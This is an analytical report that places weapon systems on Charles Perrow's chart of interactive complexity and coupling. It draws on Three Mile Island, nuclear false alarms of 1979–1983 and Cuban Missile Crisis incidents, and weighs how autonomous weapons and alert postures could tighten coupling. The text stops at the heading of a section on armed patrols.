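# Where Autonomous Weapon Networks Fall on Perrow's Chart of Complexity and Coupling

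## The chart and its two axes

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organisations, explains why some technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents even when the people running them take care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The book contains a chart with two axes, one running from linear interactions on the left to complex interactions on the right, and the other from loose coupling at the bottom to tight coupling at the top. Perrow placed 23 technologies and organisations on it, from dams to post offices, and argued that accidents are inevitable, though rare, in the top right corner, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight.

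Perrow put nuclear weapons and military early warning in the corner of the chart for complex, tightly coupled systems. Autonomous weapons do not appear on the chart. Where they belong depends on how he defined the axes, because he used "complex" and "tight" more narrowly than people usually do.

### Complex and linear interactions

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Linear interactions follow expected, visible sequences. Neither term describes how sophisticated a technology is. In the 1999 edition of his book, which a reader excerpted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), Perrow calls pharmaceutical production linear though it is far from simple, and universities complex though they use little advanced machinery. Even an event outside normal production counts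 as linear if people can see it coming. For example, when a cable snaps and a crane's load falls towards a boiler, the operator knows what will happen next.

The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi near New Orleans, which cut the hull just where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked through the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The tank affected the engine room only because the two were close together; no one had designed a connection between them. The crew sprayed water on the fire, perhaps without realising that oil was burning, and this spread it. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and withdrew, believing that oil vapour was exploding. The explosions came from three small, nearly empty gas tanks behind the door, which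 had burst in the heat.

Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists eight marks of complex interactions and sets a linear opposite beside each.

| Mark of complex interactions | Meaning, with a civilian example | Linear opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Unrelated parts sit side by side, like the tanker's cargo tank and pump room | Parts stand apart |
| Common-mode connections | One component serves several others, so its failure hits them all: a heat exchanger between two circuits | Dedicated connections |
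| Interconnected subsystems | Whole sections depend on one another: a chemical plant heats one stage with waste heat from another | Separate subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | People or materials cannot stand in for others: a specialist whose post no colleague can fill | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | An output returns and alters its own cause: a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker | Few feedback loops |
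| Multiple, interacting controls | Adjusting one thing disturbs another: in an old house, opening the kitchen tap turns the shower cold | Separate, single-purpose controls |
| Indirect information | Operators infer what they cannot observe: a reactor crew judges the water in the core from the level in another tank | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Nobody fully knows how the process behaves: engineers at a chemical plant learned only after a breakdown that lower fuel pressure did not always lower the outlet temperature | Extensive understanding |

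All of this is a matter of degree. Linear interactions predominate in every system, and even the most linear system has a source of surprise in its environment. A course review of the book at Ohio University, also titled *Normal Accidents*, illustrates the difference with round numbers: interactions may be 90 per cent linear in the systems most open to surprises of this kind, and 99 per cent linear in others.

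### Tight and loose coupling

A tightly coupled system has little slack between steps, so a failure spreads before anyone can delay the process, reorder the steps or make substitutions. A loosely coupled system allows enough delay, choice and spare capacity to absorb or contain a failure. Perrow lists six signs of tight coupling.

| Mark of tight coupling | Meaning, with a civilian example | Loose opposite |
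|---|---|---|
| No delays | The process cannot wait: a chemical reaction runs at its own pace | Delays possible |
| Fixed sequences | Steps come in one order: dough must rise before it goes into the oven | Order can change |
| One method | Only one route leads to the goal: a hydroelectric dam has few alternatives, whereas a carmaker can change materials or contract work out | Alternative methods |
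| Little slack | Supplies, equipment and staff leave no margin: a ship must catch one particular tide | Spare resources |
| Only designed-in buffers | Protection exists only where engineers planned it: a reactor's emergency coolant pumps | Buffers also turn up by chance |
| Only designed-in substitutions | Replacements exist only where someone provided them: an airliner in flight has the second pilot it took off with | Improvised substitutes |

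Two plants of the same general kind can differ on this axis. Perrow noted in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other manufacturers' designs.

Coupling can also change during a single voyage. The captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* had to reach port by high water or wait five days. He took a passage through the Scilly Islands at full speed to save about six hours. Fishing boats delayed his turn, and when the helmsman turned the wheel, the ship did not respond because the steering was still on automatic. The captain switched it to manual too late, and the ship lost 100,000 tons of oil. In *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, economic pressure moves this voyage towards the complex and tight corner of the chart, because it brought the ship closer to hazards and used up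 its slack. Air traffic control moved away from that corner once separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible, because a disturbance to one aircraft then had less effect on the others.

The two axes are independent, and four of Perrow's civilian examples show the combinations. A dam is at the top left, linear and tight. Engineers can understand the failure of one part, but they may be unable to correct it and cannot isolate it from the rest of the structure. An assembly line is at the bottom left, linear and loose. A stoppage halfway along does not combine in surprising ways with a fault near the end, and workers have time to work around it. A university is at the bottom right, complex and loose. People there interact in ways nobody planned, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class, a dean can retract a mistaken decision, and students can master a subject by different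 routes. A nuclear plant is at the top right, complex and tight, because it has hidden interactions and processes that no one can pause.

Even these placements can be disputed. Perrow's chart puts the assembly line near the loose end of the coupling axis, but the Ohio University review of *Normal Accidents* treats it as tightly coupled, because workers must respond promptly to a breakdown or turn out a long run of defective products.

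### Three Mile Island and the system accident

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Emergency pumps started, but valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked the flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have shown they were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve opened to release it and then stuck open, but a control-room light indicated that the valve had shut because it registered only the signal to close. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds, and coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the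 Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the circuit, and that level was high. Afraid that the tank would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. More than half of it melted. Perrow credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

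Perrow took this as the model of a system accident, or normal accident, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. The operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures by itself. In a component failure accident, one or more failures lead to the accident through an expected sequence, as when a dam gives way because one part has failed.

The NRC counts worker error among the causes. Perrow objects that the operators did what at least some experts had recommended months before. The manufacturer's training department maintained that it taught operators not to cut back the emergency water when a plant was losing coolant, but this crew did not know their plant was losing coolant. Another crew, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, had cut back the same emergency water in a similar accident in 1977, and the manufacturer's own experts still disagreed about the right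 response when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The manufacturer sent out new instructions afterwards, but they proved dangerous at another plant within months, and it returned to something closer to the old ones. If specialists with months to think could not settle the rule, it is hard to call the operators' choice a blunder. Perrow's claim that nobody could have prevented the accident is weaker, because by his own count the same type of relief valve had already failed at least 11 times at other plants.

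System accidents are a small minority of accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents rather than lesser incidents, and that 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year across the industry, few of them known to the public. Most famous disasters were not system accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, so he excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management.

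A system's place on the chart therefore does not determine what kind of accident it has. At the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, a piece of sheet metal that engineers had added as a safety device tore loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, even though the plant was complex and tightly coupled.

### Central and local control

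Perrow doubts that better organisation can rescue a system in the top right corner, because in an emergency it needs both central and local control. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast along a fixed path and only those at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Complex interactions require local control because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of several small failures that combine in unexpected ways. A system that needs only one kind of control can manage, as a dam does with central control and a university does with local judgement. But a nuclear plant needs operators who follow the manual immediately and also set it aside when it does not fit. Perrow recalls going over this problem endlessly without finding a way to have both kinds of control.

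Perrow argues that extra safety equipment does not remove the conflict, because every backup adds parts that can interact with the old ones. The remaining options are to abandon such systems, scale them back or redesign them. He favours modules, separate units that keep a failure from spreading, and accepts that they usually make a system less efficient.

It is unclear how firm the dilemma is. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow calls the combination of central and local control "difficult, and perhaps impossible", which stops short of ruling it out. Chemical plants seem to be a partial exception, because operators there have overridden the central automatic system and shut down affected sections by hand. Perrow expected the tension to be expensive and continuous in that industry too, but admitted he did not know the industry well enough to say. Proponents of high reliability theory, a rival school,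 put more faith in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation.

### Catastrophic potential

Perrow treats catastrophic potential, the amount of harm a system can do when it fails, separately from the chart's two axes, and it can be high or low anywhere on the chart. Dams sit on the linear side, yet the failure of a small industrial dam in 1972 destroyed the whole community of Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The accident at Three Mile Island had no detectable effects on health, although nuclear plants sit in the corner where accidents are hardest to prevent.

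A catastrophe also requires circumstances outside the machinery, such as wind direction, a nearby population and a lack of warning. After toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None had become another Bhopal, because the other conditions were missing. Position on the chart can be an even poorer guide to harm among weapons, since a small armed drone and a nuclear missile force could occupy the same spot.

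### Placing a weapon network

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This includes an air-defence battery while its crew lets it fire by itself, but not a guided missile that flies to a target a person has picked. A weapon network consists of weapons, sensors, communications, software and operators that act on one another's outputs. The network is usually a better thing to place on the chart than the weapon alone, because Perrow cautions that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, and many of those that matter to an autonomous weapon are with a radar, a data link or a crew some distance away.

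*Normal Accidents* (Charles Perrow, 1999) places mining in a region of the chart by giving reasons rather than a score, which is a good model for placing other systems. Perrow called mining fairly loosely coupled because crews can seal off affected areas and work in a different order for a time. He considered it more tightly coupled than manufacturing because some processes can't be delayed and the site leaves less slack. He also called it slightly more complex than linear because gas and pressure move through the tunnels in ways that nobody can fully anticipate.

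This report follows the same steps for a weapon network. It lists which of the fourteen marks are present, gives the evidence for each, and names the region of the chart they support. It then rates confidence in the placement as high, medium or low, based on how much is public about the system and how well the marks agree. The number of marks present doesn't measure complexity or coupling, because the marks have no common unit, limited substitution appears on both lists, and a single hidden connection may matter more than several minor ones. Some analysts doubt that anyone can measure the axes at all. The report credits each published placement to Perrow or the other analyst who made it, and labels any other placement as an application of Perrow's checklist to a system he did not chart.

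## Nuclear weapons and early warning on the original chart

Perrow's chart has three military entries: nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning and military adventures. The first two are in the complex, tightly coupled corner with nuclear power plants. "Military adventures", by which Perrow presumably meant campaigns and interventions, most likely belongs lower, with complex but loosely coupled systems such as universities. If so, ordinary warfare is a loosely coupled baseline, and automation that removes its slack would move it up the chart, toward tighter coupling.

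### Nuclear weapons accidents

This entry concerns mishaps with the weapons themselves rather than decisions to use them. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Schlosser's history, Blair (2014) finds it remarkable that none of these incidents caused a full nuclear explosion on American soil.

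Two of the accidents show which of Perrow's marks apply to nuclear weapons. In 1961 two four-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 bomber over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to Borrie's *A Limit to Safety*, one began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after all the other safety devices had failed. The sequence allowed no delay, and the only protection was what engineers had built in, both marks of tight coupling. In September 1980 a technician dropped a tool in the silo of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas. The tool bounced and pierced the missile's skin, causing a fuel leak. The missile later exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead into the air, but the warhead did not detonate.

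The arguments for complexity are proximity and limited understanding. Maintenance tools, fuel and a warhead shared one silo, and Borrie reports that until at least the 1960s American designers did not know some of the ways a weapon might go off by accident. The Damascus accident itself was fairly linear, though, because anyone could foresee that leaking fuel might explode. On Perrow's checklist, nuclear weapons accidents belong in the top half of the chart (high confidence) and on its right side (medium confidence).

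### Military adventures

A campaign against an enemy who adapts has several marks of complexity. Commanders rely on indirect information, and nobody fully understands how the enemy or the local population will respond. But units can usually wait, change the order of their attacks, try another method or improvise a replacement for lost equipment, all signs of loose coupling.

In *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts* (2013), a student paper, US Army colonel Shoults drew a version of Perrow's chart for military operations. He put counterinsurgency in the complex, loose quadrant because what works in one district may fail in the next and subordinates need freedom to experiment. He put a raid in the linear, tight quadrant because troops rehearse it from a detailed plan and must closely synchronize their actions. He put humanitarian assistance in the linear, loose quadrant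 because the goal is obvious and several agencies can reach it by different routes. Shoults admits that people could argue about the exact positions indefinitely, but his placements show that ordinary warfare covers a wide area of the chart. The baseline for an autonomous weapon therefore depends on the operation it joins.

### How American early warning worked

Early warning systems detect missile attacks and report them to the people who command nuclear forces. The American system in the late 1970s and 1980s centred on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes its timing. Satellites could detect the heat of a missile's engine seconds after launch, and computers processed the data within minutes. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the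 United States, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it about halfway through its flight. Missiles from submarines near the coast took much less time.

False alarms arrived several times a day, mostly from weather or birds. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004) reprints software developer Dan Bricklin's summary of Perrow's account of how officers handled them. Duty officers at several command centres joined a telephone conference. Every few days an alarm looked serious enough to bring in more senior officers, and a third level of conference would have included the president. At each stage officers could compare one type of sensor with another. Perrow thought the responses were probably quite well worked out because there were so many warnings.

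### Three false alarms

Shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had loaded a tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer that was mistakenly feeding the live warning system. A thousand Minuteman missiles went on low-level alert. At least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and found no sign of a launch. They suspected a false alarm within two minutes and were certain after six. The Defense Department later built a separate facility for training.

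At 1.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no indication of a launch. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and soon a display at the Pentagon showed submarine launches. SAC ordered about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers doubted that the attack was real because NORAD's sensors showed nothing, the numbers on the displays followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

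NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the error would recur, and three days later it did. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer, a computer that passed NORAD's results to the command posts. The multiplexer constantly sent filler messages to test the lines. These had the same form as an attack report, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. The failing chip replaced the zero with other digits. Borning points out that the designers had included none of the standard methods for detecting errors in such messages.

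NORAD's staff knew what they had told the multiplexer to send but had no monitor showing what it actually sent. Perrow compared this with the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island. NORAD later changed the filler messages and installed monitors.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a design meant to prevent false alarms. American satellites looked down at the Earth's whole surface, but Soviet designers aimed theirs at the planet's edge, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and less stray light from clouds and snow would reach the sensor. Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that maximised reflections from high clouds, and the system mistakenly reported several launches.

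Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. He had heard repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he later explained that he kept the alarm from his superiors because nobody would start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had been operating only since the previous year, and Forden suggests that the command may also have been unwilling to start a war based on a warning from a new system. He adds that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the glint had produced hundreds of false missiles instead of five.

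Perrow did not score these alarms mark by mark. The table applies his checklist to them.

| Alarm | Marks of complex interactions | Marks of tight coupling | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Common-mode connection: one computer fed every display. Interconnected subsystems: training data reached the live system. Indirect information: officers saw screens, not missiles | Little slack: officers had minutes. Only designed-in buffers: other sensors and conferences | Raw satellite data and radars showed no launch |
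| June 1980 | Common-mode connection: one multiplexer served several command posts. Indirect information: NORAD could not see its outgoing messages. Limited understanding: the cause stayed hidden until after a second alarm | Little slack, as in 1979. Only designed-in buffers, though the inconsistent numbers gave officers an extra clue by luck | NORAD's sensors showed nothing, and the displays disagreed |
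| September 1983 | Indirect information: the sensor registered light, not missiles. Limited understanding: the alignment was rare and the system new | Little slack. Only designed-in substitutions: no satellite offered a second angle on the missile fields | Petrov judged five missiles too few for a real attack |

Limited understanding had already caused a false alarm in October 1960, when the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. According to Borning, nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act.

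### Whether early warning belongs in the corner

The June 1980 alarm comes closest to Perrow's definition of a system accident. A broken chip, a filler message that resembled an attack report and a missing monitor combined in a way nobody had anticipated, and each would have been harmless by itself. The 1979 alarm looks more like a component failure accident, because running a realistic attack tape on a live computer will predictably show an attack on the screens. In 1983 a single natural event triggered a false alarm from a working sensor. The alarms support placing both systems on the right side of the chart, with high confidence for the American system and medium confidence for the Soviet one, because much less about it is public.

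The evidence on coupling is less clear. Borning agrees with most reviewers that the United States was not close to launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980, because the procedures gave people time to notice the computer's mistake and required confirmation from an independent set of sensors. The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a similar point in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), where she counts a few false alarms in nuclear command systems over 50 years and no resulting loss. A system whose operators can stop, confer and compare sensors has more slack than the reactor at Three Mile Island had.

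On Perrow's checklist, catching these false alarms counts only partly as evidence of loose coupling, because the radars and conferences were designed-in buffers, which are a sign of tight coupling. Nobody had planned Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles or the contradictory screens of June 1980. Chance helped in both cases, but nobody can count on the next false alarm showing an implausibly small or inconsistent attack.

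The system also had little slack compared with the speed of an attack. According to Bricklin's summary, preparing a response to a submarine-launched attack took ten minutes, so the six minutes spent on the 1979 alarm would have used more than half of that time. Blair, citing Ronald Reagan's memoirs, gives a flight time of six minutes from Soviet submarines off the American coast. If so, the first warheads of a real attack would have landed at about the time officers established that the alarm was false. The final safeguard was the Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president, and by 1987 the United States had never convened one.

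This evidence supports, with medium confidence, placing American early warning by itself on the complex side of the chart and moderately high on the coupling axis, below a nuclear plant. Perrow's higher placement makes more sense for early warning combined with silo-based missiles that must launch before an attack arrives, because the launch deadline leaves too little time for the conferences.

A false alarm would start a war only if leaders believed it and ordered a launch before anyone corrected it, so neither placement means that one eventually will. Early warning can therefore still belong in the corner despite the safeguards that Perrow credited with catching errors, but those safeguards make a place at the very top harder to justify.

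### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan carried out the most detailed test of Perrow's ideas on nuclear forces. He used formerly classified archives to examine accidents and close calls in the American nuclear arsenal. He asked whether normal accident theory explained them better than high reliability theory, which holds that good design and management can make hazardous technologies extremely safe.

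High reliability theorists expect redundancy to make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while normal accident theorists expect it to make the system harder to understand and to encourage risk-taking. The false alarms offer some support for each view. In 1979 independent satellites and radars exposed the error, as high reliability theory predicts. In 1980 a safety measure transmitted the false alarm, because the messages that reported an attack were sent only to check that the lines worked.

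They also disagree about whether organisations put safety first and learn from mistakes. Borrie gives two examples that favour Perrow. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept the Titan II missile in service longer than was safe so it could bargain it away in arms control talks. The evidence on learning is mixed. Officials fixed the fault behind each false alarm, but Forden notes that a different fault caused another false alarm only seven months after the one caused by the training tape.

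High reliability theorists expect a strong shared culture to produce the right response throughout an organisation. Sagan documented many cases of indiscipline, alcoholism, drug abuse and mental illness among people who worked with nuclear weapons, which suggests that even elite units cannot screen out such problems.

Sagan also extended Perrow's theory, which had concentrated on the structure of systems. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits him with two additions:

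- **Limited rationality.** People can attend to only so much, and in an uncertain organisation where staff come and go, problems and solutions may meet almost at random. Small failures can then combine in ways that are nearly impossible to understand.
- **Group interests.** The many organisations that run the nuclear forces protect their own goals. This made training ineffective, often prevented learning from accidents and sometimes led people to draw harmful lessons.

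These additions explain accidents without relying on wiring or reaction times. They also make the theory harder to test with the chart alone, because very different organisations could run two systems that share the same position.

Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Borrie reports that he concluded American nuclear weapons control had all the characteristics that normal accident theory associates with dangerous organisations. He doubted that a nuclear war could happen only if leaders decided it was in their interest. He also wanted to shift the burden of proof to people who expect nuclear weapons to be managed safely indefinitely, so that they would have to demonstrate it and not merely cite "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

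The close calls are strong evidence against complacency but weaker evidence that accidents are inevitable. A defender of high reliability theory can say that the safeguards held in each case. Perrow complains that accident investigators blame whatever conditions they find at the site and never examine plants that had the same conditions but no accident. A study of accidents and near misses has a similar gap, since it cannot show how often the same arrangements worked without incident. Borrie answers that a long run without disaster is little evidence about rare catastrophes, just as a century without a general European war was no guide to 1914. Borrie is right, but this limits both theories, because no outcome yet settles the matter.

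The record also covers American false alarms better than Soviet ones. In 1987, Borning could not establish whether Soviet warning systems had ever produced false alarms like the American ones, although Petrov's had happened in 1983.

*Machine Failing* (2024) criticizes both schools for neglecting how armed forces acquire software, often from contractors and with little input from the people who will use it. It proposes tracing the causes of failures back to software development. The June 1980 alarm shows why that could matter. A failed chip triggered the alarm, but designers had decided long before to format a routine test message like a nuclear attack report.

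## How alerts and crises tighten coupling

A force's alert posture, or state of readiness, determines how many steps and how much time remain before it fires. Changing that posture can move a weapon network up or down Perrow's chart even when its equipment stays the same. Until 1991 the United States kept nuclear bombers armed on runways, ready to take off within 15 minutes. President George H. W. Bush then took them off high alert, and crews moved the weapons to storage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the bombers can still take off within 24 hours. The six minutes that officers spent on the 1979 false alarm are a small fraction of the time a force needs if it must first retrieve its bombs from storage.

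### Three incidents in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, blockaded the island and raised the readiness of its forces. Sagan found through archival research that these preparations created dangers of their own.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and sounded the sabotage alarm, which alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for an imminent attack. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons and started the engines. The intruder was a black bear, as MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* recounts, and the guard soon realised his mistake. The air force had rushed Volk Field into service for the crisis. War History Online's *The Time A Black Bear Nearly Set Off A Nuclear War*, a popular account, adds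 that the base had no control tower and that an engineer had crossed the alarm wires in the hurry. Moving the fighters there therefore removed a buffer, because no controller in a tower could stop them. It also let a sabotage alarm in Minnesota trigger the order to take off in Wisconsin. Each fighter had a single pilot, and Sagan said in Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that only the pilot's determination and training stood in the way of the weapon's use.

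At four in the morning on 26 October, the United States launched an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. In *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Michael Krepon quotes Sagan's account of the launch. The missile was already waiting for a scheduled test when American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle step on a five-step scale of readiness. Crews began putting nuclear warheads on the missiles around it but left its test payload in place. They then launched it without further orders from Washington, where senior leaders did not know about it. Before the alert, a launch from Vandenberg would have looked like a test. Once crews began arming the neighbouring missiles, a Soviet observer could have taken the launch for the start of an attack, which connected a routine test schedule to the crisis. Krepon notes that Moscow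 had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time, so the lack of a sensor served as a buffer.

Just before nine in the morning on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile that would hit the area near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Another unit normally warned them about passing satellites, but commanders had given it other work during the crisis, which allowed the operators to mistake the simulated missile and the satellite for a single attack. Overlapping radars that should have checked the report were not operating, though it is unclear whether the crisis was the reason. NORAD alerted its whole command but took no further action before 9.02. Nothing exploded then, which showed that the report was false, but in a real attack this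 check would have come too late for Tampa.

By Perrow's checklist, the crisis moved American forces up the coupling axis (high confidence), because it put armed weapons closer to use and removed some of the people and facilities that could catch a mistake. It also moved them right on the complexity axis (medium confidence), because improvised bases and reassigned units created connections that nobody had planned. How close the crisis came to war is a separate question, and Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* cautions that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen.

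Greater readiness can also add slack. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and with the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, at the same time. Officers thought a double breakdown so unlikely that they ordered the whole alert force to prepare for take-off. A single failed telephone switch in Colorado had cut both links, because the telephone company had not provided the separate circuits it had promised. The command called off the alert after an American bomber already circling over Thule contacted the radar station. Having aircraft in the air gave officers another way to find out whether Thule had been destroyed.

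### Each side's alert as an input to the other's

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the political scientist Paul Bracken argues that warning systems had joined American and Soviet forces into "a single gigantic nuclear system". When one side goes on alert, the other side's sensors detect it almost immediately. The commanders who receive the warning cannot be sure what the alert means, but they take precautions because the worst explanation would be disastrous. The first side then detects those precautions and responds. This feedback loop, one of Perrow's marks of complexity, runs through two opposing armed forces.

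Bracken's model for this is the summer of 1914, when each European army's mobilisation set off others. He compares the alerts to ratchets that moved the continent towards war and could not turn back. Nothing malfunctioned, so tightly coupled forces can produce a disaster without a system accident in Perrow's sense.

Bracken accepts that a single error is very unlikely to start a nuclear war in peacetime. NORAD and other commands safely handled about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 to 1982. But he points out that going on alert removes some of the checks that made this possible, just as reports begin to flood headquarters. Several errors may then arrive together and appear to confirm one another.

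He gives an example from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The American military command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. Tension takes away political reasons to doubt that an attack is under way. Officers had such a reason during the moonrise alarm of October 1960, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

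However, Bracken's best-documented case of mutual alerts did not escalate. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft, partly to show the Soviet Union that it had noticed. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon moved back. The feedback calmed the situation because each side made a limited move that the other could interpret. Bracken expects feedback to escalate a crisis above a certain level of alert, when many forces move at once. The 1914 mobilisations support his view, but no nuclear crisis has shown where that level lies.

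### Autonomous ships in the 1962 blockade

Most of the people in these cases had at least a few minutes to ask what was going on, and autonomous weapons could reduce that time. *Sixty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Ruhl, 2022) cites political scientist Michael Horowitz's research on AI and the crisis. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz analyses autonomous weapons in terms of their faster operation and the reduced human control over battlefield choices.

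Suppose that the American ships blockading Cuba had been autonomous, with a rule to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed a certain line. A human captain who met a freighter could wait, signal to it or ask for instructions, and the president could change his mind as it approached. An autonomous ship would carry out a decision someone made when writing the rule. If a freighter with a broken engine drifted over the line, nobody on board the autonomous ship could recognise that the rule did not fit. A radio link would restore much of the slack, but only if it worked and someone had time to use it. If the Soviet escorts were autonomous too, the two fleets might exchange fire before either government knew that they had met.

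A government might want to give up its freedom of choice to deter an opponent. Soviet leaders who believed that nobody could call off the ships would have had a strong reason to turn back. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that automation could in theory strengthen deterrence this way, but expect such a threat to be hard to make credible. An opponent cannot easily inspect the software. Leaders may also not want to make the threat. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that they usually try to keep control over escalation.

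Replacing crews with this rule would remove delays and alternative methods, so on Perrow's checklist the blockade would move well up the coupling axis (medium confidence). The blockade would move right, toward complexity, mainly if both fleets were autonomous (low confidence), because neither side could know how the other's software would respond to its own.

### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

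A wargame offers some evidence about crises of this kind. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examines how AI and autonomous systems might affect conventional crises and wars. Players in the game chose how autonomous to make the systems they used in a conflict, and they used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing a line that matters to its opponent.

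The choice of setting therefore worked as a kind of alert level. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that a semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for a person's approval, a supervised one continues unless a person intervenes, and a fully autonomous one gives nobody the chance to intervene in time. The damage from a failure depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it. A player who raised the level of autonomy to look determined also lengthened that time.

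Armed forces already have settings like these. Patriot air-defence crews switch their batteries between standby and ready states, and ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how a ship's Phalanx gun operator can let an algorithm engage incoming missiles when there are too many for the operator to handle. An opponent can see dispersed bombers by satellite but may not be able to see a change in software settings, so it might miss the signal and discover the new setting only when the weapon fires.

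Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. That would matter in a case like April 1978, which ended well because Soviet commanders seem to have understood a message.

The game shows that inadvertent escalation can happen under such conditions but not how often it would. Wong and colleagues call their study exploratory and recommend games with other scenarios. As in any wargame, the result depends on how the designers represented machines that mostly did not exist yet. Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that a single technology seldom causes deterrence to fail. According to that study, the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen familiar causes of failure, which resembles Bracken's worry about coinciding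 errors.

### Armed patrols in a tense peacetime

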